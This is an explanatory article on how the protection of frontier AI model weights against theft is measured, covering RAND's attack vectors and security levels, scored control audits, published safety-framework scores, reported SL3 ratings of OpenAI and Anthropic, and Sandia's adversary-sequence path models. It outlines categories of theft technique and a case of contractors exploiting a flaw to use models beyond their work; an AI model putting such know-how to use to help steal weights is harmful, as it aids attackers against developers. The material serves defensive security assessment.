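# Measuring how well frontier AI model weights are protected from theft: scored audits, adversary-sequence models and their calibration

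## What is protected, from whom, and what can be measured

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it acquires during training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers store them as computer files, which take up terabytes for a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the best models of its day). Anyone who has a copy and suitable computers can run the model. Companies that keep their weights private therefore have to stop other people from copying them, and policymakers who rely on the companies' promises need a way to tell how well they do so. Researchers have tried to measure this protection with two main methods, scored lists of security measures and step-by-step models of an intrusion.

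### Why a copy is worth stealing

A model is expensive to train but cheap to run. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished language model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Training costs have since grown, and ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) puts the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions of dollars. A thief avoids the training cost but still has to pay for computers to run the model and needs to know its architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. RAND thinks an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

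The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards, as Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The developer cannot monitor how people use a copy that runs on someone else's servers, and whoever holds the weights can train away the model's refusals of dangerous requests.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a stolen training technique is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a stolen weight file works at once. But a technique can improve many later models, while a weight file is a single model that newer ones will overtake. Nevo argued that how much this ageing matters depends on the threat. It matters for competition between countries, although a theft might still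 give the thief years of advantage. If the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, it makes little difference that the developer has a better one a few months later.

Stealing a weight file also differs from stealing an object because the original stays intact and the developer's service keeps running. Any traces are in access logs and records of network traffic, which somebody has to check. Intruders can go unnoticed for a long time even in well-defended places. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers hid a backdoor in a software supplier's updates and chose more than 200 organisations to exploit, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. By the estimate Nevo gave, they had about 14 months of undetected access, and the public still does not know everything they copied.

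A developer with no recorded theft may therefore have suffered none, or may have missed one. No one can take back a stolen file. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

RAND expects the size of the weight files to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. The files run to several terabytes, so an engineer cannot memorise them as they could a design idea.

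### Detection, delay and response

Security engineers divide a defence against theft into three functions that depend on one another: detection (noticing an attack), delay (slowing it) and response (stopping it before it succeeds).

Suppose a burglar needs six minutes: one to force the back door, four to find and open the safe, and one to get away with the jewellery. A guard arrives four minutes after an alarm. If a sensor sounds the alarm as the back door gives way, the burglar still needs five minutes, so the guard arrives with a minute to spare. If the sensor is on the safe instead and sounds the alarm when the safe opens, the burglar needs only one more minute and is gone three minutes before the guard arrives. The sensor and the guard work equally well in both cases, but in the second the alarm comes too late to stop the theft.

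By the same arithmetic, extra delay helps only after the burglar has been detected. With the sensor on the back door, a stronger safe gives the guard more time to respond, but a stronger door does not, because the added minutes come before the sensor is triggered.

This way of thinking comes largely from the protection of nuclear sites. Sandia National Laboratories (2024), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, counts a sensor signal as detection only once an operator has assessed it and decided whether there is a threat. Another set of Sandia slides calls detection "timely" when the remaining barriers will delay the intruder for as long as the responders need. O'Reilly's *Access Delay*, a chapter of a textbook on physical protection, explains that barriers are necessary because few sites can afford a guard beside every asset.

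Detecting a theft from a computer network also helps only if staff can stop it in time, and they respond more slowly than guards at a physical site. *SoK* (2026), a paper on AI and the security of critical infrastructure, criticises researchers for judging detection mainly by its accuracy or by how fast the detector runs. In operation, the outcome depends on the whole time from detection to containment, during which staff have to validate the alert, work out what it means, escalate it, get approval, act, and confirm that the action worked. A detector that catches nearly every intrusion is of little use if the weights have already been copied by the time staff get approval to cut the connection.

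For model weights, much of the delay comes from the time needed to transfer the copy out. Two terabytes take about 44 hours at a steady 100 megabits per second, but less than half an hour at 10 gigabits per second. A response that takes two hours after an alarm would be soon enough on the slower connection but too late on the faster one.

### RAND's attack vectors, attackers and levels

Unlike the burglar in the example, who had one route, a weight thief has many. Most public discussion of these routes uses RAND's 2024 vocabulary. RAND listed 38 attack vectors, in nine categories, that bring an attacker closer to the weights. It included a technique if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, if several experts vouched for secret uses of it, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.

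| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that nobody has updated; exploiting a "zero-day", a flaw its maker does not yet know about |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff into giving up a password; cracking one |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | A wrong setting; a second, less secure copy of the weights |
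| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine learning software; imitating a model by training on its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; reading secrets from a machine's power use or noise |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a small device; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with equipment or software that the developer buys |
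| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; getting an agent hired |

A theft usually combines several vectors. An intruder might trick an employee into giving up a password, exploit a flaw to gain wider access, and then find a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. Each category can also be a separate route to the weights, so money spent defending against one does not make up for neglecting another. For example, excellent software security does not protect against an employee who takes a bribe.

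To describe who might use these techniques, RAND defined five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and access behind an operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the capacity a system at each level should be able to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced both sets of definitions unchanged in 2026.

| Level | Operation it should stop | Rough upper limit of the operation | Typical attackers |
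|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | OC2, professional but opportunistic | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone; strong groups making a low-priority attempt |
| SL3 | OC3, organised crime or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access and far fewer resources | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
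| SL4 | OC4, standard operation by a leading state | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | OC5, top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | The most capable states, on the handful of targets they want most |

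The classes describe operations, and one organisation can run operations in several classes. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 operations are rare even for them. Whether a developer needs SL4 or SL5 against a given country therefore depends on how much that country wants the weights.

Unlike the other categories, OC3 groups outside criminal gangs with employees. RAND put them together because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. A system built to SL2 is not designed to defend against insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

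The levels are worded less confidently as they get higher. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the strongest states. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, named after RAND's fifth level, is a later attempt to specify what such a system would require.

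Each level also has a benchmark, a list of controls (specific security measures) that RAND and its experts estimated to be the minimum for reaching it. The level itself is an outcome, and only expert judgement connects the listed controls to it. RAND therefore describes the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

### Three questions that get confused

Someone who asks how secure a developer's weights are may be asking whether the controls are present, whether those controls would stop a given attacker on a given path, or how often theft will occur in a year. The answers to these three questions can differ widely, even for a single control.

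Suppose a developer requires two employees to approve any export of its weights. An auditor examines the settings and approval records and confirms that the rule is in force.

A hacker then takes over both employees' laptops and uses them to approve the export. Another hacker finds an old copy of the weights on a research server that the rule does not cover. The auditor was right about the control, but it stopped neither attack. Someone could have learned this in advance only by tracing those paths or hiring a team to try them.

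Neither the audit nor the trial attack shows how many people will attempt the theft next year.

Documents, interviews and inspection of the systems can show whether controls are present. Judging whether those controls would stop an attacker requires evidence about performance: how long a barrier holds, how often staff notice an intruder, and how fast they react. Engineers can measure some of this in tests, and experts estimate the rest.

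RAND warns against substituting the price of an attack for such evidence when the attacker may be a state. A flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has the flaw can use it again for very little, so the price doesn't show that the system is safe from a state unwilling to spend that much.

The yearly frequency of successful theft depends on the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a developer that faces one attempt a year has a 5% chance of losing its weights that year. With the same controls and attackers, 20 independent attempts would raise that chance to about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and defenders fix the weaknesses they find, so the 64% is only an illustration.

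Incident records are the obvious place to look for the number of attempted and successful thefts, but they are a poor source for thefts of model weights. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate how often advanced attacks happen. Its figure of more than 100 operations a year for a leading state covers all kinds of targets and does not show how many of them are AI developers.

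This confusion affects how security ratings are interpreted. In December 2026 ProtoThema relayed a Financial Times report that security assessments had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, and took this to suggest that the companies could withstand conventional attacks but not advanced espionage. That is a claim about what attackers can do, but readers cannot tell from the rating alone whether the assessors tried to break in or went through a checklist.

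### Two families of method

In a scored audit, an assessor takes a list of controls or criteria, rates how fully the developer meets each one, gives some more weight than others, and combines the ratings into a percentage, grade or level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* applies this method to the documents in which AI companies set out how they will manage dangerous capabilities. One developer had promised controls, drawn from RAND's recommendations, that would make its weights "extremely difficult" to steal. It scored 0% on the criterion for quantitative containment thresholds because the promise contained no number. Such an audit is easy to repeat and lets outsiders compare companies, but what it measures depends on what the assessor examines. A policy shows what the company has promised, which may differ from what runs in its data centres.

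In an adversary-sequence model, the analyst maps the layers of protection between an intruder and the target, and gives each barrier a chance of detecting the intruder and a time to get through it. The analyst then follows each path to see whether responders would arrive before the intruder finished. Because a thief will look for the easiest way in, the whole site is usually judged by its weakest path. Nuclear security specialists developed the approach, and *Summary of Analysis Methodology Results of the Nuclear Security Assessment Methodologies*, by Snell, Rivers and Shull, describes an International Atomic Energy Agency project to build a "performance-based" framework for it, one that judges a protection system by how well it works. In a computer network, the paths run through stolen passwords and compromised machines instead of doors and fences, and the time needed to copy the files adds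 to the delay. The result holds only for the attacker and paths the analyst included, so it would not cover the theft of an old copy on a research server that nobody knew about.

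## Scored audits of security controls

Defence contractors and hospitals go through scored audits, and outsiders have begun to rate AI companies in a similar way. Two assessors can reach the same score using very different methods, so it helps to know how each score was calculated.

### How an assessor builds a score

The assessor first chooses which controls to check, usually from an existing catalogue. The best known is SP 800-53, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes more than a thousand controls and refinements of them. Anything the assessor leaves out cannot affect the score. If no item on the list concerns stray copies of the weights, a developer with fifty copies will get the same score as an otherwise identical developer with one.

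Each control then needs a rating scale. The simplest has two values, met and not met. A finer scale gives credit for partial work, but the assessor needs to define each step, because otherwise two assessors may score the same control differently. For example, if the control is a rule that two employees must approve any export of the weights, an assessor might give 0 if there is no such rule, 1 if it exists only as a written policy, 2 if software enforces it on the main storage system, and 3 if software enforces it on every system that holds a copy.

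Assessors can gather evidence by examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, or testing the control. For the two-person rule, they could read the policy, ask engineers how exports work in practice, or try to export a file with only one approval. These methods may give different answers, because engineers sometimes know of a shortcut that the policy does not mention, so it matters whether a rating of 3 comes from a test or from a document. Tests usually cost the most and carry some risk of disrupting the system.

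Finally, the assessor gives each control a weight and combines the ratings, most often as a weighted average. Suppose three controls have weights of 5, 3 and 1, and earn ratings of 3, 1 and 2 out of 3. The developer scores 5×3 + 3×1 + 1×2 = 20 of 27 possible points, or 74%.

### Adding points or requiring a pass

The US Defense Department requires contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information to meet the 110 requirements of another NIST document, SP 800-171, and scores their compliance. A company starts with 110 points. For each requirement it has not met, it loses 5 points if the gap could lead to serious exploitation of its network or theft of the information, 3 if the effect would be confined, and 1 if the effect would be limited or indirect.

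Here is the calculation for a contractor with 17 gaps:

| Value of the requirement | Unmet | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 | 20 |
| 3 points | 3 | 9 |
| 1 point | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 17 | 39 |

The contractor's score is 110 − 39 = 71. The maximum score is 110, but the score is not a count of the requirements met. A company that missed 22 of the 5-point requirements would score 0 while meeting the other 88, or 80% of the list. The lowest possible score is −203.

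Adding up points lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Suppose one contractor loses 5 points for lacking multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and 5 more for keeping no audit logs. Another has ten 1-point gaps, such as computers that do not lock when idle. Both score 100, but someone with a stolen password can get into the first contractor's network and leave little trace, and would have a harder time at the second.

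The alternative is to name the critical controls and fail any developer that lacks one of them. This fits theft better, since a thief needs only one way in, however strong the other controls are. But a pass-or-fail result hides progress, because a developer that has closed nine of ten critical gaps fails just like one that has closed none. The result also depends heavily on which controls are listed as critical, since each addition can turn a pass into a fail.

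The Defense Department combines the two methods in its certification programme for contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. For a conditional certificate at the programme's second level, a company needs at least 88 points. It may not have any 3-point or 5-point gaps, with a narrow exception for encryption, and must close any remaining gaps within 180 days. The contractor without multi-factor authentication and logs would therefore fail despite its 100 points. The one with ten small gaps could qualify if none were among the few 1-point requirements that the department also treats as mandatory.

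A mixed rule like this would suit model weights, because the average score across RAND's nine categories of attack could be high even if one route were unprotected.

### What justifies the weights

The Defense Department's weights reflect a judgement about consequences. Their order is easier to defend than their exact sizes. It is reasonable to treat missing logs as worse than an unlocked screen, but that does not show that a 5-point gap makes theft five times as likely as a 1-point gap.

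The right weight for a control also depends on the attacker. In announcing its study of model weight security, RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a developer's machine learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. Fixing known flaws may be enough to keep the amateur out, but a state has many other ways in. An assessor who uses the same scoring weights for both will misjudge the control's value against at least one of them. Scoring each class of attacker separately would avoid this, and RAND's five security levels follow a similar idea.

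Scoring controls is also difficult because they depend on one another. In the burglary where the alarm was on the safe, the sensor worked and the guard responded promptly, so an auditor who rated each separately would give both full marks even though the burglar got away. A weighted sum assumes that each control adds a fixed amount of protection regardless of the others, which is often wrong for detection, delay and response.

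An assessor can at least check how much the scoring weights matter by changing them and recalculating the result. If a company's rank changes under equally plausible weights, the ranking reflects the assessor's preferences as much as the company's security.

### Control lists written for model weights

General security control lists such as SP 800-171 were not written for multi-terabyte weight files. In 2026, two groups published more specific lists, both adapted from SP 800-53.

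RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. The controls are meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, and RAND expects that a developer could put them in place step by step within six to 12 months. The report explains what SL3 involves in much more detail than RAND's 2024 benchmark. RAND's summary describes the controls as a standardised framework but mentions no weightings, points or pass mark. A score based on the share of controls in place would treat every control as equally important. A developer with 200 of the 262 would score 76%, even if the missing 62 included every control that protects against a particular kind of theft.

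The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wrote the other list. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to do so within six months of deciding to. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first published in March 2026 and updated in June, has 43 controls in ten families. The list for the harder level is shorter because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and more secure AI chips. A developer would need these on top of most of the controls in existing high-security standards, so the number of controls on a list is a poor measure of how demanding it is.

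The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an "overlay", a document that reproduces NIST's text and adds to it. Many NIST controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, NIST's control on dual authorisation requires two people to approve certain actions but leaves the organisation to define which. The overlay directs developers to concentrate on operations that involve the protected models or their encryption keys, and it requires at least one approver to belong to the highest of five staff vetting tiers.

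Some of the draft's requirements contain numbers, so an auditor can check them with little room for argument. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets, and each network link between sites needs at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. Other requirements let each developer set the number, such as the hardware limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. NIST's text also calls for regular tests of whether someone could smuggle data out, but it lets the organisation choose how often to run them. The draft does not specify a frequency either, so a developer that rarely ran the tests could arguably still comply.

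The draft has no scoring scheme, and meeting all of its controls would not establish that a developer had reached SL5. The Task Force considers it an open question whether private companies can vet their staff well enough for that level without government help. The draft also has the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit its secure facilities, whereas government officials accredit the intelligence sites on which the rules are modelled.

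Security chiefs from the AI industry, including OpenAI's, contributed to the draft, though the Task Force notes that this does not imply endorsement. There is little sign that they favoured controls their companies could already pass, since the draft calls for radio-shielded buildings and networks with no outside connections, which go far beyond normal commercial practice.

### Fixed rules for turning evidence into ratings

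Two assessors using the same list of controls can still disagree. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, tried to reduce this disagreement by writing the scoring rules as a program.

An assessor scores each control from 0 to 3, where 3 is the strongest, using specified evidence such as configuration files, build logs or vulnerability scan results. The program then works through a list of attack techniques from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. For each technique, it looks up the relevant controls and returns a feasibility level from 0 to 3, where 3 means the attack is easiest to carry out. Anyone who disputes the result can trace it to the rule and the file behind it.

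The researchers also proved that the rules always return a valid level and that raising a control's score never makes an attack look more feasible. A spreadsheet of hand-written rules could easily break the second condition without anyone noticing. But the proof covers only the consistency of the rules. People still assign the scores from 0 to 3 and decided which controls count against which attacks. Huang and colleagues state that neither the scores nor the feasibility levels are probabilities.

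They tried the method on five open-source AI projects. In one experiment they raised the scores of selected controls to 3, as if the projects had strengthened them, and ran the program again. An index that sums up feasibility and impact across all techniques fell from 198 to 184 for KServe, a system for serving AI models, and from 324 to 266 for Cassava Example. For KServe, the number of techniques at the lowest feasibility level rose from 2 to 9.

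The worst technique stayed as feasible as before, because the controls that would have blocked it were outside the selected group. An attacker free to choose would have used it both times. The falling index can help a manager judge whether the security team's work is having an effect, but the feasibility of the worst technique is a better measure of whether a thief could get in.

The experiment used public code repositories, so it offers no direct evidence about the systems where AI companies store their weights. A company could apply the same approach to those systems by writing a rubric for, say, each of RAND's 262 controls. Assessors would then need access to the company's internal logs and settings.

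### Scores of published promises

Outsiders without such access can score only what companies publish. The most detailed attempt is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria each. The scale ran from 0% for a topic the framework did not mention to 100% for an exemplary treatment, with steps such as 25% and 50% in between. The researchers scored phrases like "we may consider" lower than firm commitments. One researcher scored all 12 frameworks on governance, another scored them on everything else, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

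The criteria fall into four groups with equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Only part of the risk treatment group concerns "containment measures", the security controls against theft of a model or its escape. A company's overall score can therefore differ greatly from its score for protecting weights, as these seven companies show:

| Company | Overall | Risk treatment | Containment measures |
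|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 74% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 49% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% | 0% |

The overall scores are a very misleading guide to the risk of theft. Amazon had by far the highest containment score but only about half of Anthropic's overall score. Meta scored higher overall than Amazon and Microsoft despite having one of the lowest containment scores.

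The ranking also depends on how the groups are weighted. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI comes from governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%. If the assessors had left governance out and averaged the other three groups, OpenAI would have led by about 33% to 29%. Neither choice is wrong, but a reader who cares mainly about technical measures might prefer to leave governance out.

Even the containment column scores only what companies have written about their security. Amazon earned its 74% with almost three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses, while xAI said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon may well have stronger security, but it could also just have written more about it. A company could raise its score in the next round by adding pages to its framework without changing its security.

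SaferAI also scored whether each company offered proof that its containment measures met the company's own targets. Amazon again scored highest, with 50% for using mathematical methods to verify some of its measures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got 25% for committing to tests, and eight of the 12 companies got 10% or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial role for outsiders in checking the measures, and each got 25% for it.

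A company's score for its security target can differ widely from its score for the measures meant to reach it. Meta scored 75% for saying how secure its models should be at each level of capability, but 10% for its security measures. OpenAI scored 40% for its measures but 10% for its target, because it did not say how much containment would be enough. Google DeepMind was one of only two companies to score above zero for numerical targets, and received 50%, partly for citing RAND's security levels.

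Assessors who read different documents reach different rankings. SaferAI, which assessed only the frameworks, gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a site that also considers other evidence about companies' safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI's reasons for using only the frameworks were that they are formal commitments and that companies which publish a lot of research would otherwise have an advantage.

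That decision can make scores too low for companies that keep strong security secret and too high for companies that break their promises. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety document, even though it had promised to share evaluation results. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%, which raises a question about SaferAI's independence.

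### The reported SL3 ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. These assessments appear to concern the companies' actual defences, which makes them more relevant to theft than a score for a published framework, but the public knows much less about them. The rating came from two unnamed people, and Daily Sabah noted that Reuters could not verify it. The news reports do not identify the assessors, the controls they examined or any tests they ran.

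One named expert supported the rating. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (The Free Press Journal, 2026). She considers this far below what a developer needs to defend against a state like China.

Neither company's published response disputed the level. According to ProtoThema, OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that defending against advanced states would take more investment and cooperation with the government. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli news report, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers. Anthropic's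 willingness to slow its work while competing with rivals suggests that it takes the gap seriously, but it is not clear from these steps how much of the gap it has closed.

Anthropic had already conceded part of the point in the model weight security section of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to The Free Press Journal, the company acknowledged there that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers with advanced techniques, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. The admission is more credible than a claim of strength would be, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses. It also fits the reported rating quite well. RAND's definition of SL3 includes protection against insiders, so a developer vulnerable to some of them could fall just short of SL3, although the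 most sophisticated insiders may be working for a state and belong to a higher level.

The techniques for closing the gap are already known. When RAND announced its 2024 study, it recommended seven priorities, including keeping the weights on a small number of monitored systems, giving fewer people access and hiring outsiders to attempt break-ins. It said companies could do all seven within a year, but none was yet widespread. If the reported ratings are right, two of the leading developers had still not completely secured themselves against criminals and insiders two and a half years later.

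Anthropic's August report also shows that a company's account of itself can be wrong. It corrected an earlier risk report after the company found lapses in its safeguards on platforms used by contractors, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. On the same platforms, a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the access through an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. No one took any weights, but an assessor relying on the company's records before the tip would have had no reason to lower Anthropic's score.

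### What outside auditors could see and certify

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors use confidential information to check AI companies' safety and security claims. The audits would cover model theft, among other risks. Auditors would look at the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a review of one system can miss a weakness in another. They might read internal records, interview staff and inspect how a model works inside. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team on its own premises.

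The auditors would use this access to verify specific claims, such as a statement that only a certain number of employees can reach the weights, and to judge the company's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Boards and executives would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary or redacted version.

The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits of different depth. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, which would give auditors more access to confidential information, so they would rely less on the companies' word. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4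 are not yet feasible.

These assurance levels describe how far an audit can be trusted, whereas RAND's security levels describe which attackers a system should stop. A thorough audit could establish with great confidence that a developer had reached only SL2, and a light one might report SL4 based on the developer's own statements. A useful rating would therefore give both levels, for example "SL3, checked at AAL-2". The ratings in the Financial Times report are hard to interpret partly because they came without any statement of assurance.

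The Defense Department's experience with SP 800-171 shows how much a score depends on who examines the evidence and how closely. For years most contractors calculated their own scores. One of them, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 in 2021. The next year an outside consultant, using the same list of controls and the same weights, told the company that the correct score was −142, which was 246 points lower. According to the US Justice Department, the company did not update its score until 2023, after the government had served it with a subpoena, and it paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

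Auditors are harder to keep independent when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and experiments with other ways of paying auditors. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

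Regulators in other dangerous industries had to build similar institutions around their lists. RAND studied how the United States enforces security standards in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and industry. It identified four elements that such regimes need to achieve compliance and improve security, including leadership. Even a good list of controls does little if nobody has the authority or the will to enforce it.

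### Checklists and the charge of box-ticking

Critics of security audits complain that companies learn to satisfy the auditor instead of stopping the attacker. The US retailer Target passed an audit against the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. Within three months, intruders had copied the details of about 40 million customers' cards. Target had the detection that the standard required, but it later said that its security team had seen early signs of the intrusion and judged that they needed no immediate follow-up. Brundage and colleagues list the danger that auditing could "devolve into a checkbox exercise" among the main challenges for their proposal.

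The best defence of scored audits is that the alternatives also have gaps. A team of hired hackers may find a way into a network without checking whether an employee could be bribed or whether an engineer who has left still has a working badge. An auditor using a checklist based on all of RAND's attack categories has to consider each one. This won't show how well a control works under attack, but it can find controls that are missing altogether, and doing so costs less than testing controls under attack.

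Checklists also let evaluators track a company over time. Because SaferAI kept its criteria fixed, it could see that some companies had weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, often without explanation. An expert who gave a general opinion each year might have missed this. But scores are comparable only while the list stays the same, and a list that never changes will miss new kinds of attack. One solution is to publish two scores in any year the list changes, one on the old version and one on the new.

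Repeatability can make an audit easier to game, because a company that knows exactly which systems the auditor will examine can concentrate its effort on them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to set their own criteria and protect those criteria against gaming. This partly conflicts with the wish for fixed, public rules. An auditor could keep a core set of public controls so that results can be compared, and add a few unannounced tests each time, such as requesting a weight export with one approval missing or searching a randomly chosen research server for old copies of the weights.

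Audit findings can also go out of date, because AI companies change their systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues estimate that some findings could become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer apply. Auditors would thoroughly review slow-moving matters such as governance at intervals and after a major release or serious incident, while software would continuously monitor for changes in settings. If a developer switched off the two-person approval rule to speed up a release, it would lose its points for that control the same day rather than at the next year's audit.

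## Adversary-sequence models of physical intrusion

Adversary-sequence models are easiest to apply to physical break-ins, where the barriers stand in a fixed order and engineers can measure how long each one delays an intruder. For model weights, the simplest case is someone who breaks into a building and leaves with a drive or a server.

### Sandia's models for nuclear sites

Sandia began developing these models in 1974, mostly with money from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Safeguards Methodology Development History*, by Chapman, Bennett and colleagues, describes the first two, which simulated an attack many times with random variation. One dealt with outsiders and the other with insiders, and each considered a single target and a single path. Critics objected that studying one path reveals little about a whole site, and that the simulated tactics were too simple to be believable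 even on that path.

Simulating every path in more detail would have taken far too much computer time, so Sandia split the work. Some researchers wrote more detailed battle simulations, while others looked for formulas quick enough to apply to many paths. One of these formulas was EASI, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, which Bennett (1977) presented as a method an analyst could run on a hand-held programmable calculator. EASI calculates the probability of interruption, P_I, which is the chance that responders arrive before the intruder finishes.

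Bennett and Sasser (1978) give the full mathematics in an appendix to *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, along with the keystrokes for entering an attack of up to 25 steps. They recommended EASI for quick, first-order evaluations. *EASI Model*, an appendix to Garcia's textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, still defines the method in almost the same words.

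EASI evaluates one path at a time, so later programs combined it with a search for the easiest path. The early ones ran on mainframes at government laboratories, and a nuclear site's own staff could rarely use them, according to *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process* (Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues, 2025). Simplified versions for personal computers followed from 1985. Sandia National Laboratories' *SAVI* (1989) documents one of them, the Systematic Analysis of Vulnerability to Intrusion. Path analysis is now part of international guidance, in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025).

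### An adversary sequence diagram of a data centre

An adversary sequence diagram shows the areas an intruder has to pass through on the way to the target and back, and every way of crossing from one area to the next. Here is one for an invented data centre, written as a table:

| Crossing | Ways across |
|---|---|
| Street to grounds | Fence; vehicle gate; staff gate |
| Grounds to building | Main entrance; loading bay; emergency exit; wall or roof |
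| Building to data hall | Double-door entry; emergency door; cable duct |
| Data hall to weights | Rack door; rack side panel |
| Weights to street | The way in; the nearest emergency exit |

An intruder picks one option from each row, which makes 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 paths. The last row matters because a thief has to get out again. A diagram for sabotage would stop at the rack, since a saboteur can succeed without getting out.

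The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests what the diagram would look like at a very well protected developer. The draft divides a site into Red Zones, which contain every system with network access to protected models, and Black Zones, which have no network path to them. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form an unbroken shell, normally without windows. Each entrance and exit is a "mantrap", a small space between two interlocking doors that stops one person from slipping in behind another. Sensors cover the entrances and detect movement inside.

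The draft also calls for outer layers, such as fences and controlled areas, that raise the chance of detecting an intruder before they reach the Red Zone. These layers can be more useful than their modest strength suggests, because an alarm at the fence gives the guards the rest of the break-in to respond.

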